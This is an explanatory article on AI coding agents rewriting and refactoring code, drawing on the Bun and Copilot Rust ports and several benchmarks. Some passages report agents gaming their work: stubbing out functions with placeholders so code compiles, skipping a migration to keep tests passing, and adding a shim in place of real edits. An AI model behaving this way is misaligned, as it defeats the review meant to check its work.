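# Using AI to Rewrite Hastily Built Code: Benefits and Risks

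## What is hastily built code, and why was rewriting it long thought a mistake?

Hastily built code is working software that its makers wrote before they had fully thought it through. It tends to be hard to read, slow, or easy to break. Many businesses depend on such software because a working program earns money even if it is untidy, while tidying it takes skilled labour and gives customers no new features.

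AI has greatly reduced that labour. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a program's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it has finished a task. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) cites estimates that by early 2026 developers had adopted such agents in nearly 30% of projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, and in over 75% of new ones. An agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone can review before they join the main code. A pull request may tidy one function or replace an entire program.

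Programmers were arguing about whether to replace entire programs long before agents existed, and the best-known advice was never to do it.

### Where the hurry comes from

*Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (2021) pooled answers from 653 software practitioners in six countries about why their code was in a bad state. Each described a real case from a project of their own, and deadlines were by far the most common explanation, ahead of poor planning.

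Measurements of the code itself are less consistent. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) took daily snapshots of eight open-source projects with regular release dates and ran each through SonarQube, a tool that estimates how many minutes it would take to fix the flaws it detects. Across 371 releases, some projects clearly got worse as the date approached, while others stayed about the same, so a deadline doesn't have to damage the code. But these were large, long-established projects such as Django and Kubernetes, which probably cope with deadlines better than a small company under pressure from a single customer.

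Prototypes are another source of hastily built code. *Big Ball of Mud* (Foote and Yoder, 1997) describes how sprawling systems come about. According to Packt's textbook chapter on the paper, they often start as throwaway code that a programmer writes in a few hours or weeks to show that a problem can be solved. The demonstration goes well, someone asks for another feature, and the prototype becomes the product.

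The newest source of hastily built code is AI output that people accept without much reading. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and Lazzari, 2026) defines vibe coding as describing the goal in ordinary language and checking the result by running the code instead of reading it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the name in February 2025. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who work this way, a third of them professional developers. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI code before using it. The only people who said they never check it were non-developers.

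Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 professionals in 2026 and got a similar figure, with 48% always verifying AI code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Sonar sells code-checking tools such as SonarQube, so it has an interest in the result, but the two surveys agree closely. Roughly half of professionals let at least some AI code through unchecked, and AI accounted for 42% of the code that Sonar's respondents committed.

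### Debt, legacy code and tests

Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later. The phrase goes back to Ward Cunningham, a programmer who helped build software for managing short-term securities. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, compared shipping first-time code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it "with a rewrite". Every minute spent working around not-quite-right code counts as interest.

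Cunningham was endorsing a particular kind of rewriting. His team was small, and everyone on it knew the whole program at least in outline. They revised mature sections many times while the product stayed in use, but never threw the program away and started again.

In a 2009 video, transcribed as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham complained that people had misread the metaphor, and said he had never been in favour of writing code poorly and fixing it later. He meant shipping code that reflects a partial understanding of the problem, as cleanly as that understanding allows, and reworking it as the team learns more. Most programmers now use the term for any shortcut. His narrower sense is still useful here because it separates two jobs that are often both called "cleaning up": making the code neater, and updating it to reflect what people have learned since they wrote it. An agent can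 do the second only if it has some way of finding out what they learned.

Legacy code is code still in use that is hard to change safely, often because the people who wrote it have left or its tests are poor. In *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, Feathers (2002) argued that what makes code legacy is a lack of tests, whatever its age. A test suite is a collection of automatic checks, each of which runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A programmer with a good suite can rerun it after a change and find out at once about a regression, meaning something that worked before the change and no longer does. Without a good suite, according to Feathers, a programmer can't tell whether the code is getting better or worse.

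By that definition, a program can be legacy code on the day someone creates it. Hora and colleagues examined 335 GitHub projects whose creators describe them as vibe-coded and found test files in 52.8% of them. The rate was 57.0% in a control group with similar languages, creation dates, history sizes and popularity, and it is around 90% among popular projects. Small new projects often lack tests, whether or not AI wrote them. The share of vibe-coded projects with test files is rising fast and reached 72.2% among those from October and November 2026. The researchers counted test files but did not assess the quality of the tests.

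### Four ways to change working code

People use "refactoring" and "rewriting" loosely, but the two differ in how much can go wrong. The consultancy thoughtbot complains in *Let's Not Misuse Refactoring* about teams that ask for a month to "refactor" a system and break the application while doing it. Martin Fowler, who wrote the standard book on refactoring, defines it much more strictly in *Definition Of Refactoring* (2004), as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior". On his website, Fowler adds that the work proceeds in small steps and that the system keeps working after each one. Each step is less likely to go wrong because it changes so little.

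The other kinds of change put more of the program at stake:

| Kind of change | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | The arrangement of the code: names, order, division into functions | All observable behaviour |
| Performance optimization | The method of computing something, usually in one slow part | The results, though not the speed |
| Port | The programming language, and so nearly every line | The original design and the program's behaviour |
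| Full rewrite | Potentially everything, including the design | The job the program does for its users |

A port is a rewrite that keeps the original design, so a programmer can compare each piece of new code with the old piece it replaces. In a full rewrite with a new design, there may be no matching old piece.

All of this depends on the phrase "observable behaviour", which covers everything that users or other programs can notice, including outputs, error messages, timing, file formats, and side effects such as sending an email or updating a database. The Code Whisperer's *What is Refactoring* points out that, taken strictly, the phrase rules out almost every non-trivial change, since nearly any of them risks altering something that someone could observe. In practice, programmers care about the behaviour that somebody relies on, but they rarely have a list of it. Feathers warned that once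 a system is in use, people grow to depend on what it currently does. His method for old code therefore defines correct behaviour as what the system already does, and leaves for later the question of what it should have done.

### A one-cent example

Suppose a shop gives 15% off every order. Here is the function that works out the total, in the language Python, followed by a tidier version:

```python
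from decimal import Decimal      # exact decimal arithmetic

KEEP = Decimal("0.85")           # 15% off leaves 85%

def total_old(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += round(price * KEEP, 2)    # round every line
    return total

def total_new(prices):
    return round(sum(prices) * KEEP, 2)    # round once, at the end
```

The new version is shorter, and many reviewers would prefer it. It also rounds only once, which looks more accurate. On an order with three lines of $10.05, the discount leaves $8.5425 per line. The old code rounds that to $8.54 and adds the three lines to get $25.62. The new code adds the prices first to get $30.15, takes off the discount to get $25.6275, and rounds to $25.63.

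With three lines of $10.00, both versions give $25.50, because each discounted line is exactly $8.50 and needs no rounding. Most programmers would write a test with round prices like these, and both versions would pass it.

Reading the code isn't enough to determine whether the new total is wrong. If the shop prints the discounted price of each line on the invoice, a customer who adds up three lines of $8.54 gets $25.62 and will wonder about the extra cent. An accounting program that compares line items with totals might reject the order. On an order with a hundred such lines, the gap grows to 25 cents. The function also doesn't show why each line was rounded. Perhaps somebody chose to do it years ago because an accountant complained, or perhaps the first programmer just happened to write it that way.

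### Spolsky's argument

Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software entrepreneur, used code like this to make the classic case against rewriting. His essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* appeared in April 2000, as the browser company Netscape was releasing the first public beta of version 6.0. Netscape had shipped its last major version almost three years earlier and had then decided to rewrite its browser from scratch. Spolsky thought that decision was the worst strategic mistake a software company can make.

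Programmers want to start over, he argued, because old code looks like a mess to them. But code is harder to read than to write, so almost any old code looks like a mess to someone who didn't write it, and that impression is weak evidence that the code is bad. He then imagined a simple function for displaying a window that has grown to two pages of odd-looking additions. He argued that these additions are bug fixes. One handles a computer without Internet Explorer, another a computer that is short of memory, and another a user who pulls out the floppy disk halfway through. Each bug took weeks of real use to appear and perhaps days to track down, even if the fix was two characters long. Throwing away the function discards all of that work, and there is no particular reason to expect a better result the second time, since the original team has probably moved on.

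Spolsky also argued that a rewrite gives competitors a lead of two or three years, because the company has only its old version to sell in the meantime and can't respond to the market. Microsoft once tried to rewrite its word processor, Word, and gave up. By his account, Microsoft lost only money because it had kept developing the old version during the rewrite.

He still thought companies should fix bad code, but without rewriting the whole program. A badly organized program can be fixed by carefully moving code around, one problem at a time. If a program is slow, the cause is usually a small part that a programmer can optimize or even rewrite separately.

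The argument against rewriting rests on a handful of corporate failures, and rewriting may not explain even the main one, Netscape's decline. In *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, the open-source developer Rob Landley (2007) called the argument "mostly good advice" but disputed the history. He put more of the blame on Netscape's decision to start charging for its browser, which gave Microsoft's browser an opening. He also listed rewrites that worked, including the Firefox browser and parts of the Linux operating system, whose developers test old and new code side by side. Some of the fixes Spolsky wanted to preserve also eventually become unnecessary, such as workarounds for floppy disks or Windows 95.

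Refusing to rewrite code can also be a mistake. In Britain, an internal task force examined the point-of-sale software in Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, and concluded in a report that whoever wrote it had no understanding of elementary mathematics. One of the report's co-authors later told a public inquiry that he could not get the chief architect to support a rewrite, as Computer Weekly reported in *Team working on controversial Post Office Horizon EPOSS software was the joke of the building*. The Post Office went on to prosecute branch managers over shortfalls that Horizon showed in their accounts. It is impossible to know whether a rewrite would have prevented this, but years of use did not prove that the code was sound.

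### What cheap labour changes

AI weakens one of Spolsky's two objections to rewriting more than the other, because a rewrite now takes far less time. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, an article in the software engineering newsletter Engineer's Codex (2026), lists several recent rewrites, including one that ported about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. A company that can finish a rewrite in weeks gives its rivals much less time to get ahead.

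AI agents can still lose the fixes hidden in old code. Babushka (2026), an engineer who was using an agent to rewrite a service at the time, argues in *Most rewrites serve the engineer, not the business* that rediscovering why the old code is the way it is always took more effort than typing the new code. His example is a strange timeout whose explanation sits in a chat thread from 2021. An agent that never sees the thread produces clean, plausible code without the timeout, and the old bug comes back. This is one engineer's experience and he offers no measurements, but Engineer's Codex, which is far keener on rewrites, also concedes that agents miss hidden behaviour in the old system.

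How much is hidden depends partly on record-keeping. Landley pointed out that open-source projects keep public archives of their discussions and a history of every change, so anyone can go back and see why the code got so ugly. An agent can read these records too, if it has access. If the reason exists only in somebody's memory, the agent has to ask, but it may have no sign that there is a reason to ask about.

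How far Spolsky's warning applies also depends on how long people have used the program. It applies fully to a billing system that someone wrote in a rush fifteen years ago, which may hold hundreds of fixes by now. A vibe-coded prototype from last month holds very few. Feathers was relaxed about reworking code that had never gone into use, because nobody knows yet whether it is correct, so a programmer who changes it may add few bugs compared with the number already there.

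## How does an AI agent carry out a rewrite, and what does it cost?

An AI rewrite of a large program is mostly a set of loops. An agent takes one item from a list, such as a file to translate or a failing test, and changes the code. Other agents check the change for mistakes, an agent corrects them, and the loop moves to the next item. People write the lists and instructions and decide when the work is done.

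In two large ports in 2026, Bun's creator replaced the whole program in a single merge after 11 days, while GitHub replaced the software behind its Copilot assistant piece by piece over more than three months. Engineers on both projects published accounts, but they work for companies that sell the AI tools they used, so they have a reason to present the results favorably.

### Bun: the whole program at once

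Bun runs JavaScript programs, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he ported it to Rust using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and bought Bun in December 2025.

Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Bun's programmers sometimes released memory too early, twice or not at all, which caused crashes and leaks. Rust offers memory safety, a guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it should not touch. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that breaks the memory rules unless the programmer has marked it "unsafe". Sumner had considered a strict style guide for the Zig code instead, but reviewers would have had to enforce it by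 reading the code.

He decided to port everything at once. He had ported another tool by hand years earlier and had come to think that a gradual port fills a program with temporary code that someone has to remove later. He also wanted the Rust to look like a mechanical translation of the Zig, with the same architecture, and to leave improvements until after the release, so that anyone who knew the old code could navigate the new code.

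Preparation took about three hours of conversation with Claude about how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide, PORTING.md. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says the guide is 600 lines long and quotes some of its rules. Agents could not use Rust's popular libraries for networking and scheduling, because Bun handles those jobs itself. When Rust's rules forced an agent to rearrange code, the agent had to leave a note so that anyone comparing the two versions would know why they differed.

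Memory needed a separate document because Rust often requires programmers to spell out lifetimes, which the Zig code mostly left implicit. A lifetime is the period during which a piece of data is valid. Sumner had agents read every field of every data structure, trace how the program used it and propose a lifetime. Two more agents then looked for faults in each proposal. The results went into a table, LIFETIMES.tsv, for later agents to consult. There was then another round of review for contradictions between the guide and the table, and Sumner read through both himself.

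Sumner then tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewers compared it with the original and the guide, and a fourth agent applied their corrections. He kept writing and reviewing separate because he thought an agent would be biased towards accepting its own code, as a person would. In the full port, reviewers saw only the change, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled without errors but passed a connection to another library to close and then released the connection's memory before the library had finished with it.

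The full run went wrong within about two minutes because many agents were sharing one copy of the project and overwriting each other's changes. One agent ran a command that sets aside all unsaved work, another ran the command that restores it, and then an agent ran one that discards it. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned these commands and divided the agents among four copies, 16 to a copy. At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

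None of the code worked yet. Sumner had also split the program into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Once agents had untangled the dependencies between the packages, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became the next work list. A script ran the compiler on one package at a time and sorted the errors by file, and agents fixed them in the same cycle of writing and review.

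When asked to make the packages compile, some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders and began adding long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped within a few hours. He describes this as a general rule for the port: when something goes wrong, fix the process that produces the code instead of repairing the code by hand.

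Once the program could start up and print its version number, failing tests became the work list. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. Some of them write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes, and the machine crashed several times. On Bun's servers, which run the tests on six combinations of operating system and processor, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On May 14, with every test passing on all six, Sumner checked that the tests were really running and merged just over a million added lines.

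According to Gergely's breakdown, translating the files took about two of the 11 days. Fixing the compiler errors took another half day and working through the tests took about five days, so getting the code to work took much longer than writing it.

### Copilot: one piece at a time

The Copilot runtime is the program that runs GitHub's coding agents. It manages their sessions, gives them tools and sends their requests to AI models. Several products depend on it, including the Copilot features in Microsoft's code editors. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that GitHub ported the runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, and that agents wrote most of the code.

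*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes how Stephen Toub, the engineer in charge, delivered the port in 128 pull requests instead of waiting until all of it was ready. Each pull request replaced part of the TypeScript with Rust. They averaged more than 6,000 lines of Rust each, which is still a lot to review but far less than a million.

For this to work, the old and new code had to run together. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub connected them with N-API, an interface that lets a JavaScript or TypeScript program call code in a compiled language such as Rust. GitHub could therefore replace one component while the rest of the program kept calling it. Throughout the port, the team kept releasing new versions and ran its existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program much as a user would, on the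 mixture of old and new code.

Toub's agents avoided the collisions that interrupted the Bun port. Each session had its own working copy and branch, a separate line of changes that someone merges later. A session could start child sessions, and porting the component that coordinates sessions took 15 of them. Downie, imagining using the method on his own blogging software, points out that somebody still has to fit the pieces together.

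GitHub promoted the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović, who had used a similar headline, says this is true only in a narrow sense. Toub led the port, but his colleagues reviewed the changes and built the bindings that let other programs use the new runtime.

Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, has also replaced a program while customers were using it. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) describes an AI product for office work that a small team started in January 2026 and released worldwide about four and a half months later. The team then moved the product's runtime from Python to Rust without taking it offline. The code was less than a year old, so it had had little time to collect the forgotten fixes that worried Spolsky.

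Agents wrote most of the code for Cowork, and automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change. Engineers focused on the riskier changes and those where the reviewers disagreed. On October 21, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests, or about 135 each. That figure covers everything the team merged into Cowork's backend that day, so it reflects the team's general speed more than the pace of the migration.

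### What a single pass leaves out

Bun and the Copilot runtime both had good tests and expert engineers supervising the work. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon examined what an agent does with old business software when nobody corrects it. The study, from the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Brazil, used a shopping mall management system that had been in service for over two decades. The system was written in Visual Basic 6, a language Microsoft has discontinued.

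The researchers chose 12 features, totaling 35,970 lines of code, for Claude Code to translate into C#. For each feature, they gave the agent the old code, a template for the new project and written instructions. The agent could revise its work any number of times, but it had only one session and no human feedback.

To measure success, Alves, who maintains the old system, first went through its code and listed 331 things it does. Of these, 160 were business rules, such as refusing a code that already exists, and 171 were database operations. After each session he looked for every rule in the new code. He also ran both versions and compared what they stored in the database. Equivalence is the percentage of listed items that the new version reproduced correctly.

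| Complexity of the feature | Equivalence | Average time | Average AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (6 features) | 92% | 2 min 48 s | $1.66 |
| Medium (4 features) | 81% | 6 min 42 s | $4.97 |
| High (2 features) | 47% | 7 min 38 s | $10.23 |
| All 12 | 70% | 4 min 54 s | $4.19 |

The whole experiment took 59 minutes of agent time and cost $50.29. The 47% is a rough figure because it is based on only two highly complex features, but the agent failed in a consistent way. Of the 100 items it got wrong, it left out 94 and mistranslated six.

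One omission was in the purchase request feature. When a request needed approval, the old program emailed the approvers and kept the request pending until they acted. The new version saved the request but never sent the email. Someone trying it out would still see the request appear on the screen as expected.

The agent reproduced 92% of the rules in a feature of 4,158 lines but only 67% in one of 926 lines, so size alone did not determine how many rules it reproduced. Alves and colleagues found that the agent did well when the rules were together in well-organized files but often missed those scattered through the code behind buttons and forms. Hastily built programs often scatter their rules this way, so a single pass is likely to miss more rules in the programs that most need rewriting.

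These results come from one company's software and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. The researchers deliberately used a single pass. They cite earlier work in which rounds of human feedback significantly raised equivalence, and they plan to test such feedback next.

### The bill, and what it leaves out

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a few characters long. The AI cost in the table includes only the price of tokens.

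| Project | Size | Time | AI cost | Estimate for doing it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days to merge | About $165,000 | Three engineers for about a year |
| Copilot runtime | Over 800,000 lines of new Rust | About 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | A whole team for a year or two |
| UFMG study | 35,970 lines of Visual Basic | 59 minutes | $50.29 | None given |

The estimates for manual work come from Sumner and Toub, and nobody has ported either program by hand to check them. Sumner's estimate doesn't look inflated, though, because to finish in a year, each of his three engineers would have had to port more than 700 lines every working day. Gergely compares the $165,000 token cost to a year's base salary for one engineer at a mid-tier American company. By that measure, the tokens cost about a third of what the three engineers would have earned.

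Neither company would have paid for a manual rewrite, however. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to go on fixing memory bugs one at a time. Toub (2026) likewise describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. Counting the difference in cost as money saved would therefore be misleading. Each company spent over $100,000 on a rewrite it would otherwise have done without, and whether that was worthwhile depends on how much the new code is worth to the company.

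Most of the money went on checking and correcting. The UFMG experiment cost about a seventh of a cent per line of old code, while Bun cost about 31 cents, over 200 times as much. The two projects used different models, which may explain part of the gap. But Bun's agents also reviewed every change twice and kept working until every test passed. They produced about 680 tokens for each line in the final merge, though a line of code usually takes only ten or twenty. The rest must have been mainly reasoning, reviews and code that other agents later replaced. The agents also read more than 100 tokens for every one they wrote.

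A team planning its own rewrite should expect to pay for several things that these sums leave out.

The first is preparation. Bun's test suite makes more than a million individual checks, and its developers had been building the project since 2021. A company without good tests has to write them before it can use failing tests as a work list. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* describes how Asana, which makes project-management software, had to move more than 4,000 test files off an old testing tool. Asana started in 2024, and much of the early work went into getting the codebase ready for better tests.

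These costs also exclude people's time. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting their instructions. Toub's port took 14.5 weeks. The Pragmatic Engineer uses $300,000 a year as an example of what a company might pay an engineer, and at that rate one person working full time on the port would cost about $84,000. That would add 70% to the Copilot bill before counting the colleagues who reviewed the code and built the bindings. The $50.29 in the UFMG study does not cover Alves's work listing 331 items and checking each one.

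Bun's $165,000 covers the work before the merge but not the clean-up afterwards. By July the team had gone through 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed 19 known regressions. It had also set up continuous fuzzing, which repeatedly runs a program on generated input to find crashes, and this had led to about 15 more pull requests. About 4% of the Rust code was still inside blocks marked unsafe, some of which the team intends to remove.

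The $165,000 is also a list price, and Willison (2026) noted that Sumner, as an Anthropic employee, did not have to pay it. An outside company would have to pay, though it might spend less on a simpler program or, as Gergely suggests, by using cheaper models for routine work.

### When to replace a program in pieces

Before agents, one of the main arguments for replacing a program gradually was that a full rewrite took too long. In the usual pattern Gergely describes, a team estimates nine months, but its colleagues keep adding features to the old program, and the team has to add each one to the new program too. The work is still unfinished after fifteen months and can take more than two years. This argument is weaker now because the old program has little time to change during a port that takes 11 days.

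Gradual replacement still makes mistakes easier to find. If a Copilot release broke just after a component moved to Rust, the engineers could start with the few thousand lines they had just merged. After Bun's merge, a fault could have been anywhere in a million new lines. In *i shipped rust i cant write rust*, Danjou calls merging that much code because it passes its tests "merging hope". He moved his company's command-line tool from Python to Rust one command at a time. A thin layer of connecting code let the Rust and Python commands work side by side, so the tool was always ready to release. The move took only weeks because the tool was small.

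The method depends on being able to divide the program into parts that can be ported one at a time. Separate commands work well, as do components that communicate through a stable interface like N-API. Dividing a program is harder when its parts share memory, as they do in Bun. A half-ported Bun would have needed temporary rules about whether the Zig or the Rust side should release each piece of data, and mistakes in releasing data were the reason for the port.

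Replacing everything at once makes more sense when a team can thoroughly compare the old and new programs. A guide from Anthropic describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs group, ported a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The last step was to compare the output of every command with the original's.

A team can also replace code gradually while checking that the new code's output exactly matches the old code's. Willison (2026) quotes an account of how the web browser Ladybird began moving its JavaScript engine to Rust. The developer chose self-contained parts with extensive tests, directed the agents through hundreds of small prompts, and required the old and new code to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, and he would have expected it to take several months by hand.

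Without strong tests, working in pieces is usually safer because errors are easier to trace. If a company replaces only the purchase-request feature, it can watch that feature in real use, and a drop in approvals would point to an error like the missing email in the UFMG study. If it replaces all 12 features on the same day, it has to find about 100 errors at once. Working in pieces also has a risk, because 52 of the agent's 100 failures involved neighbouring modules or links to them. Before the work begins, someone has to decide which piece will send the email.

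Even Bun released its Rust version gradually. Anthropic put that version into its own Claude Code tool in June. On July 8, more than nine weeks after the port began, Bun was still offering the Rust version to everyone else as a preview.

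## Can good code be described well enough for an AI to aim at it?

Agents follow a detailed description of better code fairly well. They do much worse when given only a general aim, because they have to work out what "better" means for that program.

### From a wish to a rule

A target description is a written statement of what the improved code should look like. It can be a general wish, an instruction file for a whole project, a detailed plan for one change, or a rule that a program can check.

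A change to gqlgen, an open-source project in the language Go, shows the difference. Go programmers used to write `interface{}` for a value of any type, and newer versions of the language let them write `any` instead. The developers of gqlgen switched to the newer word throughout the project. Someone who wanted an agent to do this could ask in several ways:

| Form | Example | What the agent still has to decide |
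|---|---|---|
| General wish | Modernize type declarations across the codebase | What counts as modern |
| Instruction file | In Go code, write `any` instead of `interface{}` | Whether to change old code too |
| Detailed plan | Replace `interface{}` with `any` in the library, templates, tests and examples, then regenerate the files that the templates produce | How to make the edits |
| Checkable rule | No Go file contains `interface{}` | How to make the edits, and everything the rule leaves out |

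To turn the wish into the rule, somebody has to know that Go has a newer word, choose to use it, and decide that the change covers old code as well as new. A search program can then find every remaining use of the old word in seconds, and an agent can repeat the search after each round of edits until there are none left.

But an agent could satisfy the rule by deleting the whole project, so it must also be given tests for what should stay the same. Tests alone aren't enough either, because the original program already passes every test of its behaviour, as Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE Refactor Bench*. They gave agents 20 tasks, such as moving a whole program to another language or framework. In 30 of their 520 runs, the agent preserved the behaviour by skipping the migration.

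Many projects keep their coding conventions in an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which some tools load into every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four agents and found that they generally followed these files. The files made the work more expensive but did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reached a similar result with two agents. When those agents failed, it was because they couldn't write the necessary code, not because they lacked information about the project.

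Both experiments counted completed tasks, so they reveal little about whether the code followed the project's preferred style. An instruction file is still a sensible place for a preference that an agent couldn't work out from the code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* recommends limiting the files to specific instructions of that kind.

### The same refactoring with and without a plan

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026; presented at ICML) measured how much the description matters by giving agents the same refactorings twice, once with a detailed plan and once with only a general goal.

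The researchers collected 100 large refactorings that human programmers had made in 87 open-source projects. These changed an average of 91.5 files and 2,605 lines each. The agents started from the code before the human's change. They had no access to the project's history and only restricted internet access, so they could not look up what the human had done.

A language model wrote both descriptions of each task, based on the human's change. The detailed plans average about 1,900 characters, while the wishes average 38, about the length of "Improve internal organization and naming".

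To score the results, the researchers had an agent write rules about code patterns that the refactoring should remove or introduce. They kept a rule only if the human's version satisfied it and the original code did not, and they tried to filter out rules about arbitrary choices such as exact names. About 81 rules per task remained. The score, which they call alignment, is:

**alignment = (1 if the tests pass, 0 if they fail) × (share of the rules met)**

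The human's version therefore scores 100% and the untouched code scores zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, met 84 of the 90 rules for gqlgen when given only the wish, so it scores 93.3% if the tests pass and zero if they fail.

GPT-5.2 had the best results of the five models:

| What GPT-5.2 worked from | Tests passed | Rules met | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed plan | 76% | 89.0% | 69.6% |
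| A wish | 87% | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| A wish, with the agent writing a plan first | 87% | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| A wish, with a judge choosing among the agent's five plans | 81% | 25.5% | 20.6% |

GPT-5.2 broke the tests less often when given only a general request than when given a detailed plan, probably because it changed much less code. It edited an average of 632 lines with the request and 1,978 with the plan.

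The other four models scored between 10.7% and 34.4% with a detailed plan. Most of them identified the right changes but broke the program while making them. Sonnet 4.5 met 67% of the rules, but the tests passed in only 43% of its tasks. In the cases the researchers examined, it tended to run search-and-replace commands across many files at once, while GPT-5.2 edited each place individually. GPT-5.2's more careful approach cost $5.17 per task, against $3.46 for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 also hit the $11 spending limit on 14 tasks, so it might have scored somewhat higher with a larger budget.

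### Planning before editing

In the plan-first version, the agent studied the code and wrote one concrete plan, which a fresh session then carried out. GPT-5.2's alignment nearly doubled, and its edits grew to about 1,670 lines. Planning seems to have led it to consider the whole project's structure instead of fixing the first flaws it found.

Planning did not help every model. Qwen3's score barely moved, and MiniMax M2.7's fell from 7.0% to 3.4%. The margins of error on the 100 tasks are also wide, at four points either way for GPT-5.2's score of 7.9% and nearly six for its 15.1%.

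The 20.6% score warrants more caution because the judge was a language model that had read the detailed description of the human's refactoring. A team with such a description would give it to the agent. But a programmer who knows roughly what they want could do the judge's job by reading five short plans and picking one, which is easier than writing a plan from scratch. Judging by the score, this would probably help, though often none of the five plans would be close to what they had in mind.

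### What a low score means

Some of the low scores reflect poor work. The developers of Mockito, a testing tool, had split one large package into five and renamed several of its core classes. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 to "improve internal organization and naming", both mainly corrected misspelled class names. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) cites research that found agents also tend to make small changes in everyday use, such as renaming variables, while human programmers more often restructure code.

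Agents also took shortcuts. The developers of Amazon's command-line tool had replaced an outside testing package with one built into Python, which meant changing 178 test files. When asked to "Update test mocking dependencies", GPT-5.2 added a small file that redirected the old name to the new package and left all 178 files unchanged. In other tasks, agents ran replace-all commands that broke the program.

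Other low scores are harder to blame on the agent. For Bytebase, a database tool, the instruction was "Refactor routing system". The human programmers had tidied the names of page addresses in the browser code. Sonnet 4.5 reorganized how the server directs requests, which is also a routing system, and met none of the rules. On the Amazon task, it updated 144 of the 178 test files but met only 15.6% of the rules, largely because it loaded the new package directly instead of through the project's own helper file. Thillen and colleagues call that result "a bit harsh".

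Alignment measures agreement with one team's choice, and a different choice may be just as good, as Thillen and colleagues acknowledge. They also have no scores for human programmers working from the same wishes, so nobody knows what a good score would be. A skilled programmer who had never seen Bytebase might pick the server too.

The gqlgen task suggests that a short description can be enough when there is one sensible way to carry it out. GPT-5.2 met every rule in that task with only a short description, because Go offers one obvious way to modernize those declarations. There are hundreds of sensible ways to "improve internal organization", and CodeTaste can't show whether the one an agent picks makes the code easier to maintain.

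### Newer models

These results come from models that are now old. On November 21, 2026, LogicStar's *CodeTaste* leaderboard still listed only the five models from the paper, the newest of which dates from March.

Other benchmarks include somewhat newer models and show agents getting better at carrying out refactorings that someone else has chosen. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* includes 70 refactoring tasks, worded the way a programmer might ask a colleague. In one, the agent has to move the code for deleting a customer's web domain into its own function. Experts turned each request into a checklist, which for this task includes creating the function, calling it from the old location and removing four imports that the old file no longer needs. Claude Fable 5 completed 54.8% of the tasks. On a sample of 30 tasks, Anthropic's Opus models improved from under 20% to 45% in eight months.

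The main failure in SWE Atlas was unfinished work, such as copying code into a new function and leaving the old copy behind. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem across 170 refactoring tasks for which experts had written precise specifications. Agents often changed the central files correctly but stopped before updating all the code that depended on them. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 41.2% of the tasks. That is well below its CodeTaste score, partly because ProMax gives no credit for a partly finished task. With a simpler set of tools, GPT-5.2 completed only 21.8%.

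A checkable rule helps catch unfinished work because searching for the old pattern lists the places the agent missed. Reading the code first also seems to help. Scale AI found that models that searched and read more of the code had higher success rates.

All of these tasks specify what the agent should restructure, so progress on them doesn't show whether newer models have become better at choosing what to improve, which was the weakness CodeTaste exposed.

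### A 55-page specification

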